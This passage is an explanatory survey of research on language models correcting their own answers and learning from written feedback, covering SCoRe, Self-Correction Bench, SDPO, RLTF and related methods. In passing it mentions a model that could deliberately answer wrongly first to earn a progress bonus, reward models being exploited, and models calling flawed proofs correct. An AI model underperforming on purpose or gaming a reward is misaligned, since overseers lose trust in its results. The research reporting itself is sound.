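Knowing when to stop changing an answer can raise accuracy a lot on a multiple-choice test. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that replaced GPT-3.5's wrong answers with randomly chosen untried options would fix half of them within two tries and reach about 88% accuracy.

Some of Self-Refine's gains came from giving the model clearer instructions in the feedback prompt than in the first prompt. In one task, the model had to write a text containing 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback prompt made it clear that all of them were required. When Huang and colleagues added this requirement to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, compared with the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported after self-correction. Self-correction then lowered coverage from 81.8% to 75.1%.

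### What makes a test fair?

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned such objections into conditions for a fair test. The method must not use information that would be missing in real use, such as the reference answer. The first answer must also be the best the model can give with the resources available for correcting it. Using a search engine only for checking breaks this rule, because the model could have searched before answering, but using a code interpreter doesn't, because there is nothing to run until the model has written a program.

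To show that self-correction beats other methods, researchers must also compare it with methods that use a similar amount of compute, such as a majority vote over several independent answers. Huang and colleagues did this for debate, in which copies of a model criticize each other's answers. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote scored 88.2%.

By these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing case of a prompted model correcting itself, except on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check the names one by one. Models could usually use reliable feedback but couldn't produce it themselves. Fine-tuning helped, but it often used more than 100,000 examples of feedback from people or stronger models.

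### Why do examples of correction teach so little?

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried supervised fine-tuning on the model's own data. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered problems from the MATH benchmark, then answered again after a standard instruction that there might be an error. One dataset, built with a method called STaR, kept the cases where a wrong answer became right. Another, Pair-SFT, paired wrong answers with right ones. The researchers also made a version of each that included pairs of right answers, to discourage needless changes.

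The table shows results on 500 test problems. The last two columns are percentages of all 500, and the last row is SCoRe, the researchers' own method.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right–right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
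| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, with right–right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Kumar and colleagues identify two reasons for the poor results of fine-tuning. One is distribution shift, which occurs because training changes the model's first answers, so the errors in the dataset are no longer the ones it makes. As training went on, the Pair-SFT model got better at correcting the original model's answers but worse at correcting its own.

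The other is behavior collapse, in which the model learns to give a good first answer and then change little or nothing. The clearest example is the Pair-SFT model trained with right–right pairs, whose second attempt never corrected a wrong answer or made a right one wrong.

Using on-policy data removes the first problem but not the second. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to reward the second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them didn't grow. On the training problems, a model can earn the same full reward by learning to correct itself or by getting the first answer right and repeating it.

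### Rewarding progress between attempts

SCoRe makes repetition less rewarding, in two stages of reinforcement learning. Stage I rewards only the second answer and penalizes any change in how the model writes its first:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(y_2) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $y_2$ is the second answer, and the KL divergence measures how far first answers to problem *x* have moved from those of the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training holds the first answers nearly fixed, so the model can increase its reward only by improving its second answers.

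Stage II rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress, α(*r*(*y*₂) − *r*(*y*₁)). With α = 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total, two right answers earn 2, two wrong ones earn 0, and a right answer followed by a wrong one earns −1. A model could exploit this by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. There is no sign that it did, since first-answer accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus.

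Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points. Before training, the second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points; after training, it raised accuracy by 4.4. Most of the improvement, 14.4 points, came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems that the second attempt fixed rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, although the trained model also had fewer errors left to fix. SCoRe's second-attempt accuracy was 64.4%, 2.6 points above the 61.8% that reinforcement learning on single answers reached on the first attempt. Second-attempt accuracy was 61.4% without Stage I and 62.6% without the bonus.

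The gain was larger in programming. On HumanEval, a Gemini 1.0 Pro model trained with SCoRe went from 52.4% on its first attempt to 64.6% on its second. A model trained with Pair-SFT repaired PaLM 2's faulty programs almost as well as the SCoRe model did (59.8% against 60.6%), but its accuracy fell by 1.8 points when it revised its own programs. Skill at repairing another model's errors therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a model can correct its own.

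Reinforcement learning also needs some existing ability to build on. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied it to models that reasoned poorly in Korean, and they didn't learn to correct themselves in Korean.

### Correcting a user's error but not one's own

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it can't recognize the error or because it doesn't check for errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by showing a model the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter inserts "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Llama corrected the user but ended its own reply without correcting the error.

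Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

If a model recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message and 20% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 20/60, or 67%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training, in tests that ranged from errors in trivial sums to real mistakes in long mathematical solutions.

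Inserted errors are easier to correct than natural ones, as Wu and colleagues found, so this figure doesn't mean that models could correct 64.5% of the errors they normally make. When Tsui showed models their own natural errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The design also can't separate the effect of authorship from that of position, because an error in the user's message comes before the model starts its reply, while an error in the model's reply comes partway through it.

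Fixing an error can be difficult too. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) attributes failed self-correction in four families of open models mainly to the models not noticing their errors while writing. But even when the researchers pointed out where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

### What ordinary training data lacks

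Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning data that rarely show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. People write and prefer polished answers, and synthetic datasets inherit that preference. Tsui counted words that often begin a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "Hold on". In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained none. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning traces are much longer, which accounts for some of the difference, and "But" doesn't always begin a correction.

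Fine-tuning gives more direct evidence. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 5,306 short traces from one of the reasoning datasets. The average blind spot over three test sets fell by 76%, from about 0.90 to 0.22, although the test sets were mostly mathematical and more than 98% of the traces were not. The model can't have learned much of the necessary mathematics from these traces, so it more likely learned to go back and check. It was still far from reliable. When its reply contained an error inserted into a GSM8K solution, it reached the right answer 36% of the time.

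Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the 14 models' blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. This suggests that the models already had much of the ability to correct themselves. It may also explain why a little LoRA training was enough here, whereas Ye and colleagues found that LoRA couldn't teach correction from retry data. Their model was pretrained only on error-free solutions, while Llama's pretraining data presumably included many texts in which people correct themselves.

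Tsui also took the average difference between a model's activations in the two versions of the test. This gives a direction that represents whether the error is in the user's turn or the model's. Shifting the activations toward the user's side made two models correct more of the errors in their own replies. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

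### How well do current models correct themselves?

The 2023 conclusion no longer holds in general. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five newer models to revise their answers without outside feedback, and average scores rose on every benchmark. The gains were largest on SAT problems, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula and can easily check a proposed solution. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% on these problems, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%.

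A model's score can rise after revision even when it is doing a good deal of guessing. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11.0% to 13.5%. But it abandoned about three-quarters of its right answers, and its score rose only because it had so many wrong ones to replace. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a majority vote, so their results don't show that revision is the best use of the extra computation.

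Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for when revision pays. If *a* is first-answer accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)f - as$$

On GSM8K, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning corrected 48.1% of its wrong answers and made 4.2% of its right ones wrong. This raised its accuracy by 6.5 points from 79.5%. At the same rates, a model that started at 95% would have lost 1.6 points, so revision helps a strong model only if it spoils very few right answers. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started with 1,220 of 1,319 questions right, then corrected 27 answers and made 31 wrong, although a token limit cut off many of its chains of thought. Across 29 open models, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of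 model and benchmark.

Reasoning models can also correct themselves before they give a final answer. Tsui found that their blind spot was small or even negative. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that errors in a model's earlier output make further errors more likely, and that prompting the model to check itself didn't fully prevent this. It also found that the effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, according to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026).

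Much of what looks like self-correction in reasoning models doesn't change the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) located every point in a chain of thought where a model had reached a possible answer. Across eight reasoning models, more than 90% of the reasoning after the first possible answer merely confirmed the answer already reached, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. This later reasoning used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. These figures leave out corrections made before the first possible answer, such as a recalculated step, so they understate how much the models correct themselves.

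Kang and colleagues then tested whether training on text full of checking improves a model's first answers or its later corrections. They took correct chains of thought that reached the right answer more than six times and cut them off at the first occurrence, the second, and so on up to the sixth. This gave six versions of the data, each with 28 million tokens. Two models scored about four points higher on average when trained on the version with the longest chains than on the one with the shortest, even though the longest-chain version covered only half as many questions. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

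According to *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), models rewarded for right final answers learn to correct themselves as a by-product, but this self-correction can fail badly when the earlier reasoning is misleading. The paper's method trains self-correction directly by corrupting part of a sound chain of thought and rewarding the model for still reaching the right answer.

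### Models that check their own proofs

The clearest successes come from mathematical proofs, where a model can use a lot of computation for checking. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) used only prompts. A model writes a proof, reviews it as a strict examiner, revises it and repeats the process. A proof must pass five reviews to be accepted. With no tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When each model instead chose the best of 32 separate attempts, they scored between 21% and 38%.

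Some of that gain comes from longer thinking, since Gemini almost always used up its token limit on the first attempt and each further step let it use more tokens. Huang and Yang also ran the whole procedure an unspecified number of times, so the comparison doesn't control for computation. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) notes that Aletheia, a system based on Gemini Deep Think, has since applied the same cycle of writing, checking and revising to research mathematics.

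Shao and colleagues trained this ability into DeepSeekMath-V2. Before that training, their model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore had it write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, and rewarded both:

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}$$

The model's assessment of its proof adds to the reward only if the grade matches the verifier's and the faults it lists are real. A model can receive 0.24 for a worthless proof if it assesses it accurately, but receives nothing if it calls the proof perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1.

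The verifier learned from experts' grades, so the training depended on outside feedback, but the finished model can check and revise its proofs alone. The proofs improved substantially as Shao and colleagues allowed it more attempts, up to eight. In a larger search, with 64 initial proofs per problem and 64 checks of each, it solved five of the six Olympiad problems. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. On the problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

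## How does written feedback enter reinforcement learning?

Critiques can prepare a model for reinforcement learning, as CAFT did, but the reinforcement learning itself usually relies on one score per attempt. The common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each score with the average for the same problem. The score doesn't show where a wrong solution failed, and GRPO can't use a written comment that does, such as "You forgot what the film cost."

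A simple way to use written feedback is to add a comment on the model's first attempt to the conversation, let the model try again and reward both attempts. This improves the second attempt, but Song and colleagues found that it usually improves the first no more than training on single attempts does. The model learns to answer well after a comment, but the objective doesn't require it to apply what it learned when there is no comment. The objective would be just as valid if the comments were replaced with meaningless words. Most users want a correct answer on the first attempt, so training has to use the comments to improve that attempt.

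### Rereading an attempt with the feedback in view

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, published in January 2026, Hübotter and colleagues do this with a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It has four steps:

1. The model attempts a problem several times.
2. The environment returns feedback, such as an error message from a failed program.
3. The same model receives the problem together with the feedback and acts as its own teacher. It writes nothing new, but computes how probable each token of the original attempt is now that the feedback is in view.
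4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback toward its probabilities with the feedback.

If *x* is the problem, *y* the attempt and *f* the feedback, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

The bar means that training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

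Minimizing this loss is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which each possible next token gets its own credit, the change in its log-probability:

$$A_t(\hat{y}) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the model has written "$9 * 50000" in the film problem and the next token is either an equals sign or a minus sign. Without feedback, the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With "You forgot what the film cost" in its context, it gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The equals sign gets a credit of log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, and the minus sign gets +1.39, although the model never wrote it. This position adds 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39, or about 0.83, to the loss. A token in Step 1 that has a probability of 0.95 with or without the comment gets a credit of zero. In the earlier example with two right attempts out of eight, GRPO gave every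 token of the wrong solution a credit of −0.25.

The method doesn't need a stronger model or a second attempt. The only extra work is computing the teacher's probabilities, which is much faster than generating text. But the method works only if the model is capable enough for the feedback to change its probabilities in the right places.

### What did SDPO gain?

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated attempts.

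The experiment seems to use the same 131 problems for training and evaluation. The feedback came from half of each problem's tests, and the final score came from all of them. The comparison with GRPO is still fair because both methods had the same advantage, but it gives little evidence of how either would perform on new problems.

Besides error messages, the feedback shown to the teacher included the solution from another attempt at the same problem, if one had succeeded. The table shows how the contents of the teacher's prompt affected the results in slightly shorter training runs.

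| What the teacher saw | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct solution by the student | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Error output alone did no better than GRPO, but it added nearly six points when the teacher also had a correct solution. Showing the teacher the failed attempt made it more likely to repeat the failure. It got the same test output as the student 30% of the time, compared with 10% when it wasn't shown the attempt.

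Averaging the credits over each attempt, so that all its tokens got equal credit as they do in GRPO, reduced the gain but still beat GRPO. The feedback was therefore useful even when the training signal didn't show where the error was. Fine-tuning on correct programs written by the teacher, much as ILF fine-tunes on refinements, reached only 42.7%.

The teacher also had to change slowly or not at all. When it always used the student's latest weights, training eventually broke down and accuracy peaked at 36.1%. A teacher whose weights followed a moving average of the student's reached 49.3%, and one that never changed reached 48.8%.

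SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size. The lead was small for the smallest Qwen3 models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Small models may be unable to work out what an error message implies, which would explain this pattern. Mixing the two kinds of credit helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the eight-billion-parameter one.

### Training the first attempt on the second

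Song and colleagues published another approach, RL from Text Feedback (RLTF), in February 2026. In one version, RLTF-SD (self-distillation), the model writes a second attempt after reading a critique. RLTF-SD then trains the model to produce that second attempt from the original problem alone. SDPO, by contrast, doesn't generate a second attempt or use the reward in its loss.

If $y_1$ is the first attempt, $y_2$ the second and *R* the reward, RLTF-SD adds this loss to ordinary reinforcement learning:

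$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\big(R(y_2) - \bar{R}_1\big) \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\right]$$

Here $\bar{R}_1$ is the average reward of the *first* attempts at the problem. Subtracting the average of the second attempts is more common, but it removes the signal when the critiques work. Suppose two of eight first attempts at the film problem are right, and all eight second attempts are right after a critique. Subtracting the second-turn average gives each second attempt 1 − 1 = 0, so the model learns nothing from them, while subtracting the first-turn average gives each 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If second attempts succeed 95% of the time, all eight are right in about two-thirds of groups, so with a second-turn average the model would learn nothing from most of the successful second attempts.

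Unlike ILF, RLTF-SD can also learn from incorrect second attempts, which get −0.25 in the same example. Fine-tuning only on correct second attempts did worse in the experiments.

The loss treats $y_2$ as if the model had written it without the critique, the bias that *FBOS-RL* objects to. Importance weights would correct this bias in theory. But the weight for a whole answer is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the critique makes each token of a 500-token answer 1% more probable, the weight is about 0.007. Song and colleagues found that such weights made training unstable even with a limit on their size, and that training worked better without them.

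*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* uses revised answers more sparingly. When every attempt at a problem fails, it replaces one of them with a successful refinement. In a group of eight, this raises the average reward from 0 to 0.125. The refinement then gets a credit of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125, so GRPO has a training signal again. On open-ended chat tasks, where a judge model decided which attempts succeeded, reinforcement learning from scores alone needed about 2.2 times as many training steps as this method.

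### Predicting the critique

The other version of RLTF, RLTF-FM (for feedback modeling), trains the model to write the critique itself. Its extra loss is the negative log-probability of critique *c* given the problem and the attempt:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)\right]$$

Critique Fine-Tuning trains on this target alone, while here it is added to reinforcement learning over two turns. Song and colleagues argue that predicting critiques helps most when success is rare. If a model solves one problem in a thousand, it needs about a thousand attempts to get one reward, but every failure comes with a critique to predict. Their analysis also suggests that rare rewards shape only a small part of the model's internal representation and that critiques can train more of it. They prove this only for a simplified model with a fixed set of attempts, so it may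 explain the results below, but that has not been established.

The experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the much larger Qwen3-235B wrote the critiques. The table shows how well Llama did on its first attempt, with no feedback. The last two rows are scores out of 10 from judge models.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, one turn | GRPO, two turns | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
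| Knights and Knaves (who is lying?) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

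Both versions of RLTF beat one-turn and two-turn GRPO on every task in the table. On first attempts, two-turn GRPO did about as well as one-turn GRPO on most tasks. The clear exception was Binary Matrix, where two-turn GRPO did nearly as well as RLTF. RLTF's gains were very large on the other two puzzles, where the training and test problems were of the same kind, and much smaller in mathematics.

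The content of the critiques mattered. RLTF-SD did clearly worse when the model was told only whether its answer was correct. However, the critiques came from a much stronger model, Qwen3-235B, while GRPO was trained without help from a stronger model. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on Qwen3-235B's own answers, so it can't show whether critiques are the best use of Qwen3-235B.

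RLTF-FM also lets the model criticize and revise its own answers at test time. These revisions helped more when training included the prediction loss, but the scores leveled off after a few rounds.

### Can learning from a better teacher make a model worse?

Self-distillation assumes that moving the student toward a better teacher improves the student. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, June 2026) proves that this assumption can fail even when the teacher earns a higher average reward. The proof covers the loss above and the variant that SDPO uses in practice.

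The problem can arise even with only three possible answers. The numbers below are illustrative and loosely follow their proof. The last column shows the student after a small SDPO-style step, which moves its log-probabilities a tenth of the way toward the teacher's.

| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 60% | 8% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 75% | 5% | 67% |
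| Bad | 0 | 20% | 35% | 25% |
| Average reward | | 0.425 | 0.625 | 0.413 |

The student mostly gives mediocre answers, which the teacher avoids. The step moves probability away from them, but because the student rarely gives excellent answers, more of that probability goes to bad answers than to excellent ones. In this small example, the damage is temporary, because if the teacher stayed the same, further steps would eventually bring the student to the teacher's probabilities and an average reward of 0.625.

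A second proof shows that training can settle permanently on a worse policy. SDPO gives each token credit for the disagreement between student and teacher at that position, but none for disagreement that the token causes later. In mathematics, the teacher might not disagree with a poor choice of method at the start, even if it causes problems ten lines later. In the two-step problem that Agrawal and colleagues constructed, the first choice gets no training signal, so the student stays at an average reward of 1/3, while training that accounts for later disagreement reaches 2/5.

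Their method, DistIL, changes both parts. It replaces the KL divergence with the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_{a} \pi_T(a) \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. A small idealized step then moves the student's probabilities, rather than their logarithms, toward the teacher's. In the example above, moving a tenth of the way would raise the average reward to 0.445. DistIL also passes disagreement at later tokens back to the earlier tokens that led there.

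In practice, DistIL improved modestly on SDPO. Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% on four sets of science questions with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 48.2%, 46.7% and 40.5%, respectively. The proofs show that SDPO can fail, but these results suggest that it usually doesn't fail badly. However, SDPO became less stable in long runs, especially on biology questions, where the chance of finding a right answer in 16 attempts fell sharply after about 100 steps.

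### Which form of feedback works best?

SDPO's results depended on what the teacher saw. Kara and Ersoy (2026) studied this in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* by training Qwen3-1.7B on 282 difficult mathematics problems with three kinds of feedback: a right-or-wrong score, a reference solution, and comments that followed the model's own solution step by step. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the comments with access to the reference solution. It copied each correct step word for word and rewrote wrong steps with as few changes as possible.

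| Feedback | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the majority answer among 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Score only (GRPO) | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% |
| Step-by-step comments | 35.8% | 56.7% |

The credit assigned to each token suggests why the comments did better. A reference solution usually differs from the student's in approach and wording, so the teacher lowered the probability of almost every token the student had written, even when the student's solution was entirely correct. With step-by-step comments, the teacher favored the correct steps and lowered probabilities sharply only near the error.

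Copying the correct steps was essential. When the comment only stated that a step was correct, the teacher again lowered the probability of that step's tokens. Kara and Ersoy suspect that copying helps because the model generally tends to repeat text from its context, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the best feedback here worked more as a correction close to the student's own text than as a critique. That would match the ILF experiments on code, in which training on repairs of the model's own programs helped more than training on equally correct solutions written from scratch.

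The study is small, with only 30 test problems, and each figure in the table is the best over all saved versions of the model. A difference of 5.3 points in average accuracy amounts to fewer than two problems. The teacher used Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, while the student didn't. Some of the lead over GRPO may therefore come from imitating that mode. Such imitation can't explain the difference between the two kinds of written feedback, since both used the same teacher.

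Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used localized feedback to train its commercial model Composer 2.5. It inserted a short hint at the point where the model could have acted better, for example just before a bad tool call. The model with the hint served as the teacher, and the model without it served as the student.

### Do the gains carry over to new problems?

*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (October 2026) raised the most serious doubts about self-distillation. It retested SDPO and a related method that shows the teacher a correct solution, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and OLMo-3-7B. The gains didn't consistently extend to unseen problems in code, science, tool use and mathematics. The paper attributes these gains largely to overfitting or to the transfer of reasoning behavior the model already had, rather than to the information in the feedback.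 It also found that self-distillation often changed the weights in a quite different direction from training on the reward, as one would expect from the proofs by Agrawal and colleagues.

These findings weaken the case for SDPO as a general way to improve reasoning, particularly since the main LiveCodeBench experiment seems to have tested the model on its training problems. They apply less directly to RLTF, which uses the reward to decide which second attempts to reinforce.

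*Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) studied agents that alternate between reasoning and searching. An agent with feedback in its prompt (the teacher) often did better than the same agent without it (the student), but training didn't reliably pass this improvement on to the student. After an early gain, the agents fell back on the same templates for reasoning and searching whatever the question, and the teacher's probabilities then offered little to learn from.

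### When almost every attempt fails

SDPO relies on correct solutions from other attempts, but on a hard enough task there are none. To address this, *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a reflection on the cause of each failed attempt before it acts as the teacher. The model also keeps a list of lessons from earlier failures, which goes into the teacher's prompt along with any correct solution found so far.

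One test of this method used Manufactoria, where the model writes programs in an unfamiliar language to recognize patterns of colored symbols on a tape. In one case, a program rejected every tape that began with a symbol outside the pattern. The model added a lesson to skip such symbols and keep looking. Its next program got stuck in a loop when the tape ran out, so the model added another lesson, and the program it wrote after that passed every test.

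Qwen3-4B solved 0.4% of the test problems before training. Training with one attempt per problem at each step raised this to 1.0% with SDPO and 35.8% with reflections and lessons. An error message shows that a program failed but often not which decision caused the failure, which the reflection identifies. But on another task, performance declined later in training, so Zhang and colleagues suggest switching to GRPO once the model succeeds often enough for scores to be informative.

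### Learning from what the environment returns

Agents get a response to almost everything they do, such as a database record or an error from a tool. These responses describe what happened without judging whether the action was good. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the ideas behind SDPO and RLTF-FM to learn from such feedback. Its agent predicts how the environment will respond to each action and learns from a teacher that has seen the real response.

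Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 27.2% of customer-service tasks from τ-bench in at least one of four tries. Self-distillation alone raised this to 29.4%. Training only to predict responses, which doesn't teach the agent which responses to aim for, lowered it to 20.1%. Using both raised it to 38.7%, compared with 33.3% for GRPO, which had access to rewards that the combined method didn't use. Learning to predict responses evidently helped the teacher interpret them, since the teacher's success rate rose from 30.1% to 46.7%.

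### Learning from users' next messages

Chatbot users often reveal what was wrong with an answer in their next message. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies that yes, water is wet, and the user complains that the answer should have been one word. With the complaint in its context, the model assigns a lower probability to everything after "yes". SDPO uses this change as a training signal, without anyone having to label the message as feedback or write a better answer.

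In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations between users and older OpenAI models, selected because they contained signs of dissatisfaction or requests for changes. The model's score on AlpacaEval, which compares chatbot answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on the instruction-following test IFEval rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were about half as large, and performance on difficult prompts fell slightly.

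Training on the same conversations raised Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 46.1% with SDPO, but lowered it to 18.9% with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate the answers. Many of those answers had disappointed the users, and they came from older models that were weaker on many of the tests. Imitation made every part of the answers more probable, including the criticized parts that SDPO could make less probable.

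Many user messages aren't feedback. When a user asked for an email and then posed an unrelated multiplication problem, the token credits were close to zero, so the model learned almost nothing from the second message. But SDPO doesn't distinguish a reasonable complaint from an attempt to steer the model toward unsafe behavior, and the model can adapt quickly. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85% of the time.

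Cursor instead converts users' interactions with its coding model into reward signals, updates the weights and tests the new version before releasing it. A full cycle takes about five hours.

### Stretching an expert's comments further

Some tasks need an expert to judge them, but no expert could comment on every attempt in a long training run. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) uses the expert's comments to train a reward model, which then scores the attempts. The reward model starts as a copy of the model in training and learns to write the assessment the expert would give before it gives a score. As training changes the attempts, the expert comments on a fresh sample, and the reward model learns from those comments too.

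The expert in these experiments was a stronger AI model. Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for experiments in AI alignment research. The new method performed as well as training directly on the expert's scores, with a third as many expert assessments for the stories and a tenth as many for the research plans.

The written assessments made the reward model harder to exploit. When it learned only from the expert's scores, the expert found the stories getting worse within 200 training steps of each update, even though the reward model's scores for them kept rising. With full assessments, the reward model stayed reliable for much longer. In a smaller experiment, the comments alone worked as well as comments and scores together, so most of the useful information seems to be in the comments.

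Even with these savings, the method needs far more assessments than a human expert could supply. The story-writing run that fully matched the standard began with 20,000 assessments and added 10,000 at each update. Another version put the comments into a grading guide in the reward model's prompt and used about 3,000 assessments for the stories, but it achieved only 35% of the possible improvement.

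## What happens when feedback is wrong or is applied too widely?

When training uses tens of thousands of comments, a model usually writes them, and some will be false. Wang and colleagues read a sample of GPT-4o critiques and found objections to correct steps, missed mistakes and vague explanations. A true comment can also do harm if the trained model follows it where it doesn't apply. For example, a model trained on the comment "You forgot what the film cost" might start subtracting a fixed cost in problems that don't have one.

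### False critiques in the training data

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*, argue that a critic trained on one model's critiques picks up that model's errors. Their method, MultiCritique, combines critiques from four models:

1. GPT-4 reads a request and writes a description of the task, criteria for a good answer and, except in mathematics and programming, a reference answer.
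2. GPT-4, Claude Instant, Qwen-1.5-72B and InternLM2-20B each criticize the same answer with this information in view. Each lists separate flaws, with their location, severity and a suggested fix.
3. GPT-4 reads all four lists and sorts every point into one of seven categories according to its quality.
4. GPT-4 merges the accurate points into one critique and corrects or drops the others.

The four models don't discuss the answer with each other, because in early trials they were too easily swayed by one another's opinions.

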